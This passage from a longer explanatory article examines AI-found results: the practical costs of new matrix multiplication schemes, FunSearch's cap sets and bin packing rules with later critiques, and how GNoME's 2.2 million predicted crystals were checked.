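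Additions matter less when a scheme works on blocks, but they can still cancel a small saving in multiplications. For large matrices, the total number of operations is roughly a constant times the matrix size raised to the scheme's exponent. The constant is 6 for Strassen's method with 15 additions and, according to the Lille catalogue, 7⅜ for one efficient version of the 48-multiplication scheme. On those figures, the new scheme needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows. A matrix of that size would fill eight terabytes at the usual precision.

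Small improvements in the constant move the crossover a long way. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* reaches a constant of 7, which lowers the crossover to about 32,000 rows. A change of basis lowers the constant further, but it also helps Strassen's method.

Additions also take longer than a count of operations would predict, because they involve little calculation for each number moved in or out of memory. Adding two 1,024-by-1,024 blocks means reading both and writing a third, with one operation for every three numbers moved. Multiplying the same blocks by the usual method moves as many numbers if everything fits in fast memory, but performs about 680 operations for each number moved. A chip that can calculate faster than it can fetch data will therefore be idle for much of an addition.

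Rounding error is a separate problem, because the exact check on a scheme assumes exact arithmetic. Contributors to the thread on the 48-multiplication scheme pointed out that AlphaEvolve's search did not measure how errors build up. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic have since worked on this in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026). The catalogue lists their more accurate version with a constant of 9 3⁄16, which means it needs about 25% more operations than the efficient version for large matrices. The two versions have the same rank, so a table of records would not distinguish them.

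AlphaDev's routines reached a standard library, but commercial chips for matrix calculations still commonly use the ordinary method, according to *AlphaEvolve-Based Rank-48 Algorithm for 4×4 Real-Valued Matrix Multiplication* (Napoli, 2026). Napoli designed a circuit for the 48-multiplication scheme and compared it with one for the ordinary method. The new circuit needed less hardware only when the input numbers were longer than about 40 bits, and it was slower and used more power. Neural-network chips usually work with much shorter numbers, so the hardware saving would not apply to them.

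A recent speed-up increased the number of multiplications, whereas all these records reduced it. GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026) reports that researchers at ETH Zurich replaced one high-precision matrix multiplication with dozens of multiplications of four-bit numbers. Anyone choosing methods by the number of multiplications would have rejected this one, but on Nvidia's B300 chip it ran up to 83 times as fast as the chip's own double-precision routine, because most of the chip's computing power is in its four-bit units.

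## 2023: FunSearch finds larger cap sets and a different packing rule

In December 2023, DeepMind announced FunSearch, a system that evolves short programs with a language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it mainly to cap sets and bin packing. FunSearch found a record-breaking cap set, which a computer can check exactly. It also found a packing rule that contradicts one people use in practice, but the evidence for the new rule is its average performance on test problems, and the old rule usually performs better on a wider range of problems.

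### What counts as a cap set

A cap set is a set of points in a grid, no three of which lie on a line. Each point has *n* coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and addition is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they sum to zero in every coordinate, which happens when the three values in each coordinate are all equal or all different. In the card game Set, the cards are points in a four-dimensional grid and players look for lines, so a cap set is a layout of cards that contains no line.

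In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. There are four ways to choose three of them, and none gives a sum of (0,0):

| Three points | Sum modulo 3 |
|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (1,2) |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,2) |

No fifth point can be added to this set. Any two points determine the third point on their line, and the six pairs in the set give (0,2), (1,2), (2,0), (2,1) and, twice, (2,2), which are all the remaining points.

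In any dimension *n*, the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set of size 2^*n*. In three dimensions that gives 8 points, but the points of the form (*a*, *b*, *a*² + *b*²) form a cap set of 9. The maximum in six dimensions is 112. The exact maximum is unknown in every higher dimension, according to Grace and Voloch's *Algebraic capsets* (2026).

Thackeray (2022) proved in *The cap set problem* that no cap set in seven dimensions has 289 points. An eight-dimensional grid consists of three seven-dimensional slices, so a cap set there can have at most 3 × 288 = 864 points. The record before FunSearch was 496. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, mathematicians had no consensus on what the right answer should be.

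### A million rewrites of one function

In eight dimensions there are about 3^1600 possible sets, far too many to try them all. In FunSearch, a programmer first writes a fixed program, the skeleton, which gives every point a priority, goes through the points from highest priority to lowest, and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The language model can change only the function that assigns the priorities and doesn't propose a cap set directly.

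At the start, this function gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton then takes the points in numerical order, in two dimensions it adds (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), which would complete a line, and ends with the four points in the example. In eight dimensions, the same order gives the 256 points that contain no 2. To get a larger set, FunSearch has to find a better order.

It does so by repeating a short cycle:

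1. FunSearch picks two priority functions from its collection, favouring those that are short and score well.
2. It puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the better one second, and adds an empty version 2.
3. The language model fills in version 2.
4. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid result.
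5. The new function joins the collection with its score.

FunSearch keeps several separate collections of functions, called islands, so that one mediocre idea can't take over the whole search. Every four hours it empties the worse half and restarts each from the best function on a surviving island.

DeepMind used Codey, a Google language model for writing code, without training it further for these problems. The results took on the order of a million samples, and DeepMind chose a fast model over a better but slower one. The search could work even if most samples were useless, because the evaluator scored every function by running it.

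### Checking 512 points

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large, which shows how hard the search was, but one valid set is enough to establish the result.

The 512 points form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. For each pair, the checker calculates the third point on the line and looks for it in the set. Where the two points agree in a coordinate, the third has the same value, and where they differ, it has the remaining value from 0, 1 and 2. For example, the third point for (0,0,1,2,1,0,2,2) and (0,1,1,0,2,0,2,1) is (0,2,1,1,0,0,2,0). A set containing all three would not be a cap set. In FunSearch's set, the third point is missing for every pair, so the set is valid regardless of how it was produced.

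It is also easier to show that this result was new than it is for most theorems, because a set larger than every published one can't be a copy of one of them. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which describes a new version of FunSearch, still gives 512 as the largest known size in eight dimensions, but warns that any model trained since 2023 may have had the record-breaking program in its training data. If such a model reaches 512, it may be reproducing a known answer.

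The check doesn't show that 512 is the maximum, and Thackeray's bound doesn't rule out sets of up to 864 points. Specialists still learned something from the set, because the priority function was short enough to read. The team simplified the function by hand into an explicit construction that shares some properties with the best possible set in six dimensions.

### A faster growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum size of a cap set grows with dimension than about its value in any one dimension. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a larger cap set in a higher dimension. Repeatedly combining a set of *s* points in *n* dimensions with itself this way makes the size grow by a factor of *s*^(1/*n*) per dimension. The sets of 0s and 1s give a factor of 2, and in 2017 Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that the best possible factor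 is at most about 2.755.

By this measure, the 512-point set is worse than the 112-point set in six dimensions, with a factor of 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181 compared with 2.196. The best factors come from combining small cap sets in more elaborate ways, following a recipe called an admissible set.

An admissible set is a list of vectors whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. All the vectors have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. For any three vectors, there must also be a position where their entries are, in some order, 0, 1 and 2; 0, 0 and 1; or 0, 0 and 2. Yves Edel used such sets in 2004 to reach a factor of 2.2174. Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, raised it to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades.

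FunSearch searched for admissible sets as it had for cap sets, using a priority function and a skeleton. It first found one with 12 positions and seven nonzero entries per vector, which raised the factor to 2.2184. The team then read the code and noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the three positions within any group leaves the whole admissible set unchanged, a symmetry nobody had programmed FunSearch to look for.

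The team then restricted the search to sets with the same kind of symmetry. That left far fewer possibilities, so FunSearch could handle longer vectors. It found a set of 3,003 vectors with 15 positions, then one of 237,984 vectors with 24 positions. The larger set gives a factor of 2.2202. In *AI Finds A Way*, the developers attribute the largest part of the improvement to this restriction.

A growth rate concerns infinitely many dimensions, which no computer can test one by one. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that FunSearch only had to supply a single finite object. A computer can check that its 3,003 vectors are admissible, although there are 4.5 billion ways to choose three of them. The new bound then follows from Edel's construction, through a proof that people had written years before.

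DeepMind called the increase in the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 the largest improvement in 20 years. It was more than three times as large as Tyrrell's, the only other improvement in that time, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound.

### Cap set records up to 2026

*X-evolve* (2025) describes another system that combines a language model with evolutionary search. The system matched FunSearch's two best admissible sets, then found one with 27 positions and 1,270,863 vectors, which raised the factor to 2.2203.

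People made the larger advances in 2026 by changing the construction. Naslund announced a factor of 2.22175, and in November *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) proved that the factor is above 2.2292. Unlike the building blocks in earlier constructions, Lu's contain lines, but a separate colouring of the positions keeps these lines out of the final set.

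| Year | Result | Growth factor of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Edel | 2.2174 |
| 2022 | Tyrrell | 2.2180 |
| 2023 | FunSearch | 2.2202 |
| 2025 | *X-evolve* | 2.2203 |
| 2026 | Naslund | 2.22175 |
| 2026 | Lu | 2.2292 |

Lu's construction starts from FunSearch's 512-point set. Deleting one coordinate from every point makes some points coincide in pairs, and the 160 places where this happens form the core of one of Lu's blocks. The set therefore helped improve the growth factor, even though its own factor is only 2.181. *Caps and Wickets* (2024) applies the bound of 2.2202 to a question about how many triples a network can have without containing a certain pattern.

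In *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) proved that for every cap set, there is another in some higher dimension that gives a larger growth factor when combined with itself. No search can therefore find a single cap set that gives the best factor this way. The proof guarantees only a tiny gain, which for the record factor of 2.2203 changes the 452nd decimal place.

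Tyrrell had conjectured from calculations that a factor of 2.233 is possible, slightly more than Lu's. The upper bound is still about 2.755, so the true value could be much higher than either.

### Best fit and the rule that replaced it

In the online version of bin packing, items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. Programs that assign jobs to computers face this problem. The usual rule is best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that can still hold it. First fit, the other common rule, puts each item in the first bin with enough room.

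Best fit sounds sensible because it saves the large spaces for large items. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) cites a 1984 proof that best fit wastes very little space when item sizes are spread evenly between zero and half a bin or less. No such proof covers the items on which DeepMind tested FunSearch, so best fit was only a rule of thumb for them.

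FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority for the next item. In one set of tests, the bins hold 150 units and the items range from 20 to 100. The evolved function is a list of 11 conditions, but Herrmann and Pallez show that it comes down to two instructions:

- If the item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, put it there, choosing the tightest fit.
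- Otherwise, put it in the first bin where it would leave more than 21 units free, which may be a new bin.

The rule therefore never leaves a gap of between 8 and 21 units, which almost no item could fill because none is smaller than 20. Best fit has no such restriction, so it can leave 10 units that no later item can use.

Suppose that items of 80, 60, 70 and 90 arrive in that order:

| Item | Best fit | FunSearch's rule |
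|---|---|---|
| 80 | Bin 1, 70 left | Bin 1, 70 left |
| 60 | Bin 1, 10 left | Bin 2, 90 left |
| 70 | Bin 2, 80 left | Bin 1, 0 left |
| 90 | Bin 3, 60 left | Bin 2, 0 left |

FunSearch's rule opens a second bin when the item of 60 arrives, although the first bin still has room. The last two items then fill both bins exactly, whereas best fit needs a third bin.

The sequence 80, 60, 80, 60 reverses the result. Best fit puts an 80 and a 60 in each bin and uses two bins. FunSearch's rule does not put an 80 and a 60 together, because that would leave 10 units, so it uses three. Which rule is better therefore depends on which sequences are likely to arrive.

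### What the packing percentages measure

DeepMind compared the rules on two families of test problems. The OR problems are a standard collection with items of 20 to 100 units, and the number of items increases from OR1 to OR4. In the Weibull problems, the bins hold 100 units and the item sizes follow a bell-like distribution similar to those in many real scheduling tasks. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the best possible packing. The best packing can be planned with all the items known in advance, so an online rule usually can't match it.

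| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The lead on OR1 is tiny. Each problem has 120 items with an average size of about 60, which need at least about 48 bins. Half a percentage point is therefore about a quarter of a bin per problem, or about five bins over all 20 problems. A problem with 100,000 Weibull items takes about 40,000 bins, and FunSearch's rule saves roughly 1,500 of them.

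Anyone can run the rules and count the bins, so the figures are as easy to check as the 512-point cap set. But a cap set that passes the check is valid forever, while a packing rule is useful only if it also saves bins on untested problems. The test results support predictions only about problems of the same kind, and DeepMind evolved each rule on items from the same distribution as its tests. It found that every run of FunSearch beat best fit, so the result wasn't one lucky run, but all the runs used those distributions.

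### Other items, other bins

FunSearch's Weibull rule beat first fit and best fit when bins held 100 units, but did worse than both when they held 500. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), which introduces a rival system, reports that the rule packed 1,000 items into the larger bins using 6.75% more bins than the lower bound.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran a much broader test, with 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. They compared five traditional rules with five that language models had helped to evolve, three of them from FunSearch. Best fit came first overall and had the best average on 10 of the 12 datasets. The FunSearch rule with the 11 conditions came second, usually close behind. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every dataset, including one with Weibull items. On average, it used 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with under 6% more for best fit.

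Adjusting the numbers in the evolved rules made little difference. Sim and colleagues think the rules are generally too specialised for tuning to help, although they name the one with 11 conditions as an exception that carries over to other kinds of problems. Their results do agree with DeepMind's on the kinds of problems for which FunSearch evolved the rules. A warehouse that always handles the same mix of items might reasonably prefer a specialised rule.

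Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit beats the rule with the 11 conditions on average when there are fewer than about 90 items of 20 to 100 units. That rule keeps bins open for better matches, which helps only if those matches eventually arrive.

### A simpler rule written by people

Herrmann and Pallez turned the idea behind FunSearch's rules into a rule with just two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. An item goes into the bin it fits most tightly if that would leave at most *a* units free. Otherwise it goes into a bin where it would leave at least about *b* units free, or into a new bin.

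For items of 20 to 100 units, they chose *a* = 5 and *b* = 24. Over 1,000 problems, this rule beat best fit by 2.71% on average and FunSearch's rule by 0.71%. For the Weibull items, a version with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21 beat best fit by 3.39% and FunSearch's rule by 0.12%. The leads over FunSearch are small, but finding *a* and *b* took only a few minutes on a laptop. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment.

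The two researchers admit that knowing that something better than best fit existed may have helped them. They also started from FunSearch's rules, so their work is partly evidence that those rules were useful. But they deny that FunSearch made a discovery on an established open problem. They found no earlier study of online packing with these particular distributions and suspect that nobody had thought the question important.

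Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that the evolved programs are easy to interpret. The list of conditions was fairly clear, but the Weibull rule calculates a score for each bin and then subtracts the previous bin's score. They could work out what it did only by comparing its choices, item by item, with those of another simple rule. They found that it avoids gaps of up to about 20 units, a number that appears nowhere in the code.

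### Davis's criticism

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he points out that the language model receives two functions and has to write a third like them, with no information about what they are for. He argues that a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have had no chance to use their mathematical ability.

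FunSearch's developers largely agree with Davis. They believe the model makes little use of the problem's context and describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. Users can add notes about the problem, so the model can have more information about it than Davis suggests. His objection is a reason not to treat the 512-point set as proof that a language model understands mathematics, but it doesn't affect whether the set is valid, because the check on the 130,816 pairs doesn't involve the model.

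The model contributed more than random changes would have. Davis describes a test on admissible sets in which DeepMind replaced the model with a fixed list of hand-written code changes. That version needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 points of the best possible score. FunSearch's best run started 1,161 points short of that score, was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and reached it after about 1.7 million. DeepMind had also tried building the sets directly with reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaTensor, but Alhussein Fawzi told Davis that it didn't scale to large problems.

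Davis gives 99.99% of the credit for using the symmetry to Ellenberg, who was on the FunSearch team and co-authored the upper bound. But Davis considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project, and notes that it was possible only because FunSearch produces code that people can read.

He also asks how many other problems DeepMind tried before choosing which to report. The paper reports that FunSearch succeeded in four of 140 runs on one problem, but not how many problems it failed to solve in any run. That number does not affect the cap set result, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to use the method on a new problem.

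Davis expected FunSearch to be among the least promising ways of applying AI to mathematics, but this looks wrong now that AlphaEvolve, which works in a similar way, has set records in matrix multiplication. He was right that the method needs a quick automatic score for every attempt. In bin packing, the choice of score was also its weakness, because FunSearch's evaluator rewarded rules for saving bins on one distribution of items, which did not ensure that they would work on others. The rule with the 11 conditions worked fairly well on other distributions, but the Weibull rule failed badly.

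## 2023: GNoME predicts 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023, a few weeks before FunSearch, DeepMind announced GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a system that proposes crystals and predicts which of them are stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.2 million new structures, "many of which escaped previous human chemical intuition". These predictions are harder to verify than a cap set, which a computer can prove valid, because no calculation can prove that a crystal will form. Almost all of the structures have passed a simulation but have not been tested in any other way.

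### Which formulas chemists expect to work

Chemists rely on rules of thumb because there are far too many possible compounds to try. In *Computational Screening of All Stoichiometric Inorganic Materials* (2016), Davies, Butler and colleagues counted more than 10^12 ways to combine four elements in small whole-number ratios. Two simple rules reduced that to about 10^10.

One rule is charge balance, which chemists test by assigning each element a formal charge, called its oxidation state. Aluminium usually has a charge of +3 and oxygen −2, so Al₂O₃ balances and AlO does not. The other requires the element that attracts electrons most strongly to have the most negative charge.

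A crystal must be electrically neutral overall, but the list of charges that each element may take is a rule of thumb, and the results depend heavily on it. Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, tested formulas from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal properties. With a generous list, 96.5% of the formulas balanced. Only 59.7% passed the strictest version, which also applied the rule about attracting electrons and allowed a charge only if it made up at least half of an element's recorded occurrences. Among experimentally reported perovskites, a large family of crystals with the formula ABX₃, tightening the list cut the share that passed from 90.7% to 34.9%.

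Chemists also look for new compounds by substitution. They take a known crystal and replace one element with a similar one, as when cadmium replaces zinc in zinc sulfide. They can also swap two zinc ions (+2 each) for a copper ion (+1) and a gallium ion (+3), which gives CuGaS₂.

The new ions have to fit. For perovskites, chemists compare the radii *r* of the three ions:

*t* = (*r*_A + *r*_X) / (√2 × (*r*_B + *r*_X))

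They expect a perovskite if *t* is between about 0.7 and 1. NaSbO₃ has a *t* of 0.92 but forms a different structure, which Davies and colleagues attribute to strong bonding between antimony and oxygen.

### How often real crystals break Pauling's rules

In 1929 the chemist Linus Pauling published five rules for how ions arrange themselves in a crystal. They treat each positive ion as the centre of a polyhedron with negative ions at its corners. Chemists had used the rules for 90 years when *The Limited Predictive Power of the Pauling Rules* (George, Waroquiers and colleagues, 2020) tested them statistically on about 5,000 known oxides.

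| Pauling's rule | Result for known oxides |
|---|---|
| 1. The relative sizes of the ions determine how many negative ions surround a positive one | Correct for 66% of the surroundings tested |
| 2. The bonds that reach a negative ion balance its charge | Almost exactly true for about 20% of oxygen atoms |
| 3. Polyhedra tend not to share edges, and especially not faces | 63% of connected pairs share a corner, 27% an edge and 10% a face |
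| 4. Polyhedra around highly charged ions with few neighbours tend to stay apart | 40% of structures are exceptions |
| 5. A crystal has few different kinds of site | In about 70% of structures, each kind of positive ion has only one kind of surroundings |

Quartz follows the second rule. Each silicon ion has a charge of +4 and four oxygen neighbours, so each bond counts as 4/4 = 1. Each oxygen touches two silicons, and 1 + 1 balances its charge of −2. Indium phosphate, InPO₄, exists even though none of its oxygens balances. A bond from phosphorus counts as 5/4 = 1.25 and one from indium as 3/6 = 0.5. Some oxygens touch one of each, for a total of 1.75, and others touch one phosphorus and two indiums, for a total of 2.25.

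Only 13% of the oxides satisfied rules 2 to 5 together, so a chemist who rejected every oxide that broke one of these rules would reject 87% of the real ones. Some of the rules do describe real tendencies. Among positive ions with at most eight neighbours, fewer than 2% of connected polyhedra share a face, as the third rule would suggest. But aluminium oxide, one of the most familiar oxides, has shared faces.

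Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, found an even lower share, 6.5%, among a wider range of ionic crystals. They used AI agents to search for better rules and kept eight. Together, the eight rules rejected 91.1% of crystals that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, for example by squashing them or swapping ions, but also 18.2% of the real crystals. So even when rules are chosen to fit known crystals, a violation is a reason to recheck a predicted compound but doesn't refute it.

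### Density functional theory and the convex hull

Calculating a crystal's energy gives chemists a more general test. An exact quantum calculation would have to account for how every electron affects every other, which is impossible for all but tiny systems. Density functional theory (DFT) instead uses the electron density, which describes how concentrated the electrons are at each point in space. In principle, the density is enough to determine the lowest energy, but nobody has a usable exact formula for one part of that energy, so researchers approximate it with a formula called a functional.

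The program starts from a proposed arrangement of atoms and calculates its energy and the force on each atom. It then shifts the atoms until the forces almost vanish, a step called relaxation. The resulting energy isn't enough to establish that the compound is stable, because its atoms might reach a lower energy by forming other substances.

In an example with two invented elements, A and B, energies are in electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements, which are therefore at zero. The only known compound is AB, at −0.60. The energies of mixtures of A and AB lie on a straight line between those of A and AB. A quarter of the atoms in A₃B are B, halfway between none in pure A and half in AB, so the line is at −0.30 there.

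If A₃B has an energy of −0.26 per atom, it lies 0.04 above the line. Its four atoms have a total energy of −1.04, but two atoms of A and one unit of AB have −1.20, so decomposing into them would lower the energy. If A₃B is at −0.35, it lies 0.05 below the line, and decomposing would require energy. A₃B then becomes a new corner of the convex hull.

This also changes the standard for other compounds. Suppose that somebody also proposes A₂B, at −0.41:

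| Compound | Energy | Hull before either discovery | Distance from it | Hull with A₃B added | Distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.05 below | −0.35 | On the hull |
| A₂B | −0.41 | −0.40 | 0.01 below | −0.433 | 0.023 above |

A compound's place on the hull is provisional because researchers may later find a better competitor. A₂B, for example, counts as stable until A₃B is added to the comparison.

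Compounds above the hull can exist too. Diamond has a slightly higher energy than graphite but lasts because its atoms can't easily rearrange. According to *Anomaly-Detection-Driven Screening of Thermodynamic Stability from Composition Descriptors Alone* (2026), the Materials Project has 62,247 entries more than 0.01 eV per atom above the hull, and 24.2% of them are linked to compounds with reported syntheses. *Expanding the Material Search Space for Multivalent Cathodes*, a search for battery materials, treated any compound less than 0.2 eV above the hull as one that could probably be made. Distance from the hull is a guide to what chemists can make, with exceptions in both directions.

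### Loosening the filters

Before GNoME, researchers used chemical intuition to narrow their searches because DFT was too slow to test billions of candidates. GNoME's neural network estimates energies much faster, so DeepMind could consider candidates that the usual filters would have rejected. The system generated these candidates in two ways.

The first method was to alter known crystals. DeepMind used a statistical model of which ions replace one another in known compounds. The original model gave uncommon elements a low probability and counted unfamiliar swaps against a candidate, so DeepMind removed much of that penalty to favour discovery.

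GNoME also allowed partial substitutions, which replace some of an element's ions and leave the rest. For example, replacing half of the B ions in a perovskite, A₂B₂O₆, with a second element produces a double perovskite, A₂BB′O₆, which replacing all of them can't do. At first the team required the charges to balance after a partial substitution, but later dropped the requirement to get more candidates. Altering known crystals produced more than a billion candidates. Of the 381,000 crystals that ended up on the hull, 232,477, or 61%, had at least one partial substitution in their history.

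The second way started from a chemical formula alone. Here the usual charge rule would have excluded Li₁₅Si₄, a known compound of lithium and silicon, because lithium at +1 and silicon at −4 give a total charge of 15 − 16 = −1. DeepMind allowed metals to have a charge of zero and let up to two elements have charges between two of their usual values. Silicon can then have an average charge of −3.75, which balances the formula.

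A formula doesn't specify where the atoms go. If the network predicted that a formula was stable or within 0.05 eV per atom of stability, the team generated 100 random but physically sensible arrangements and relaxed them with DFT. For some formulas, only a few of the 100 calculations reached an answer.

### How the network learned from DFT

GNoME's network treats a crystal as a graph, a set of points with links between them. Each atom is a point, linked to every atom less than 4 ångströms (0.4 billionths of a metre) away. At first the network has only the element at each point and the length of each link. Over several rounds, it updates its description of each atom using the descriptions of that atom's neighbours, so information gradually spreads through the crystal. A final step uses the updated descriptions to estimate the crystal's total energy.

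A newly proposed crystal hasn't relaxed yet, so its atoms may be too close together or too far apart. GNoME therefore estimated each crystal's energy at 20 volumes, from 80% to 120% of the original, and used the lowest value. It took the median estimate from ten separately trained networks and used the spread of their estimates to gauge uncertainty.

DeepMind trained the first version on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project and then repeated a cycle:

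1. The system generated candidates and the network estimated their energies.
2. For each formula with promising candidates, DFT calculated the energy of the structure that the network rated lowest.
3. The DFT results, including those for candidates that turned out to be unstable, became training data for the next network.
4. Newly found stable crystals became starting points for further substitutions.

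Six rounds improved the network greatly. The hit rate is the share of the candidates the network chose that DFT calculations showed to be stable relative to the Materials Project.

| Measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in energy per atom | 0.021 eV | 0.011 eV |
| Hit rate for altered crystals | Under 6% | Over 80% |
| Hit rate for formulas, with 100 random arrangements each | Under 3% | 33% |

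Merchant and colleagues put the hit rate in earlier work at 1%. At that rate, finding one stable crystal takes about 100 DFT calculations, compared with fewer than two at GNoME's 80%. The network also made accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements, although it had not been trained on any.

Both the error and the hit rate measure agreement with DFT. If DFT is wrong about some family of compounds, a network trained on its results will tend to learn the same mistake and still score well. The 0.011 eV error also doesn't apply directly to the energies on the published list, because those come from DFT calculations. It mainly affects which crystals GNoME missed.

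### From 2.2 million to 381,000

All 2.2 million structures lie below the hull formed from earlier databases. Many compete with one another, as A₂B and A₃B do, so only 381,000 remained on the updated hull. With the older entries that stayed there, this made 421,000 stable crystals, up from 48,000.

Merchant and colleagues describe this as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". The actual factor is about 8.8. The word "known" is a bigger problem, because only about 20,000 of the earlier 48,000 came from experiments, and the other 28,000 came from computer searches. The expanded list consists of crystals that are stable according to DFT calculations, and nobody had made most of them.

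In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) equate the 2.2 million crystals with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. They appear to have based this on the 28,000 computed materials found over about a decade. At that rate of 2,800 a year, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. But the 28,000 were on the hull of their time, and most of the 2.2 million are not on GNoME's final hull. Counting only the 381,000 that are on it gives 136 years.

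The claim that GNoME went beyond chemists' habits has better support. The crystals it predicted to be stable include more than 45,500 new prototypes, or basic patterns of atoms, compared with about 8,000 in the Materials Project. Swapping all the atoms of one element for another leaves the pattern unchanged, so such swaps could not have produced the new prototypes. The looser filters therefore led to different proposals, but this doesn't show that the proposals were right.

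DeepMind also presented the list as useful for finding materials. A search of it found about 52,000 layered materials, compared with 1,000 identified before, and 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries. These candidates passed filters on calculated properties. Before a battery maker could use the possible conductors, someone would still need to make them and measure how well they conduct.

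### DeepMind's checks

The team first repeated some calculations with r²SCAN, a more accurate functional than the one it had used for the search. Of the new crystals with two or three elements, 84% remained stable, compared with 90% for the Materials Project. Of the four-element crystals it tested, 86.8% remained stable. Most of these predictions therefore don't depend on errors in the first functional. But the check could not show whether the real material has a different arrangement of atoms, because the new calculations kept the proposed one.

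The team then compared GNoME's database with the 3,182 formulas that the Materials Project had added since March 2021, the date of the Materials Project data that GNoME started from. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them, and 91% of those had matching structures. This is good evidence that GNoME finds the same crystals as other researchers' methods. But the Materials Project includes theoretical entries, so a match there doesn't necessarily mean anybody has made the compound.

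In the strongest check, the team searched the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database in January 2023 for compounds that GNoME had also predicted. The database contains mostly experimental structures.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Formulas that matched, after rounding to whole numbers | 4,235 |
| Structures that the software could read | 4,180 |
| Structures that matched GNoME's | 736 |
| Of these, new discoveries since the project began | 184 |

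DeepMind had evidence from real samples that GNoME's predicted atomic arrangements for these 736 crystals were at least close to correct. The crystals include Li₄MgGe₂S₇, an optical material, and Mo₅GeB₂, a possible superconductor.

Merchant and Cubuk told the public that outside researchers had created all 736 "new structures" in "concurrent work". According to the paper's methods section, only 184 were new since the project began, so the other 552 had apparently been in the literature already. Those 552 are still a fair test of whether GNoME can predict a structure missing from its starting data, but they are not new materials.

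The 736 matches also can't give a success rate for the whole list. They are 0.2% of the 381,000 and not a random sample, because a compound could match only if somebody had made it. A success rate would require knowing how often chemists tried to make one of GNoME's crystals and failed, and failed attempts rarely reach a database.

The 736 matches out of 4,180 don't mean that GNoME was wrong about the rest. One formula can have several structures, and chemists may have made a different structure from the one GNoME predicted. Disordered compounds have fractions in their measured formulas, and rounding these to whole numbers may have paired some of the compounds with ordered predictions. Merchant and colleagues think their matching was conservative and that 736 is probably a lower bound.

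DeepMind's announcement also cited a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that had made 41 compounds, a result that chemists soon disputed.

### Ordered crystals at absolute zero

For nearly all of the 381,000 crystals, then, the check was DFT, which compared the energies of perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. DFT can't represent disorder, so researchers have to replace a disordered compound with an ordered approximation. In *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project*, Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025) note that there is more than one way to do this, and warn that the approximation may not match a material made at high temperature, where many arrangements can coexist.

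Heat favours disorder because there are many more ways to mix atoms than to sort them. Suppose two similar elements equally share one kind of site, and these sites hold one in five of the crystal's atoms. At 1,000 °C, perfectly random mixing lowers the free energy, which determines stability at that temperature, by *kT* ln 2 ≈ 0.076 eV per shared site (*k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature). That is about 0.015 eV per atom of the whole crystal. If the ordered version's energy is only 0.010 eV per atom lower, it is the stable form at absolute zero, but the random mixture is more stable at 1,000 °C. The atoms may then move too slowly to become ordered as the sample cools.

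*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* reports a related bias. DFT datasets overrepresent complex orderings of transition metals, which chemists rarely achieve in practice because of this effect.

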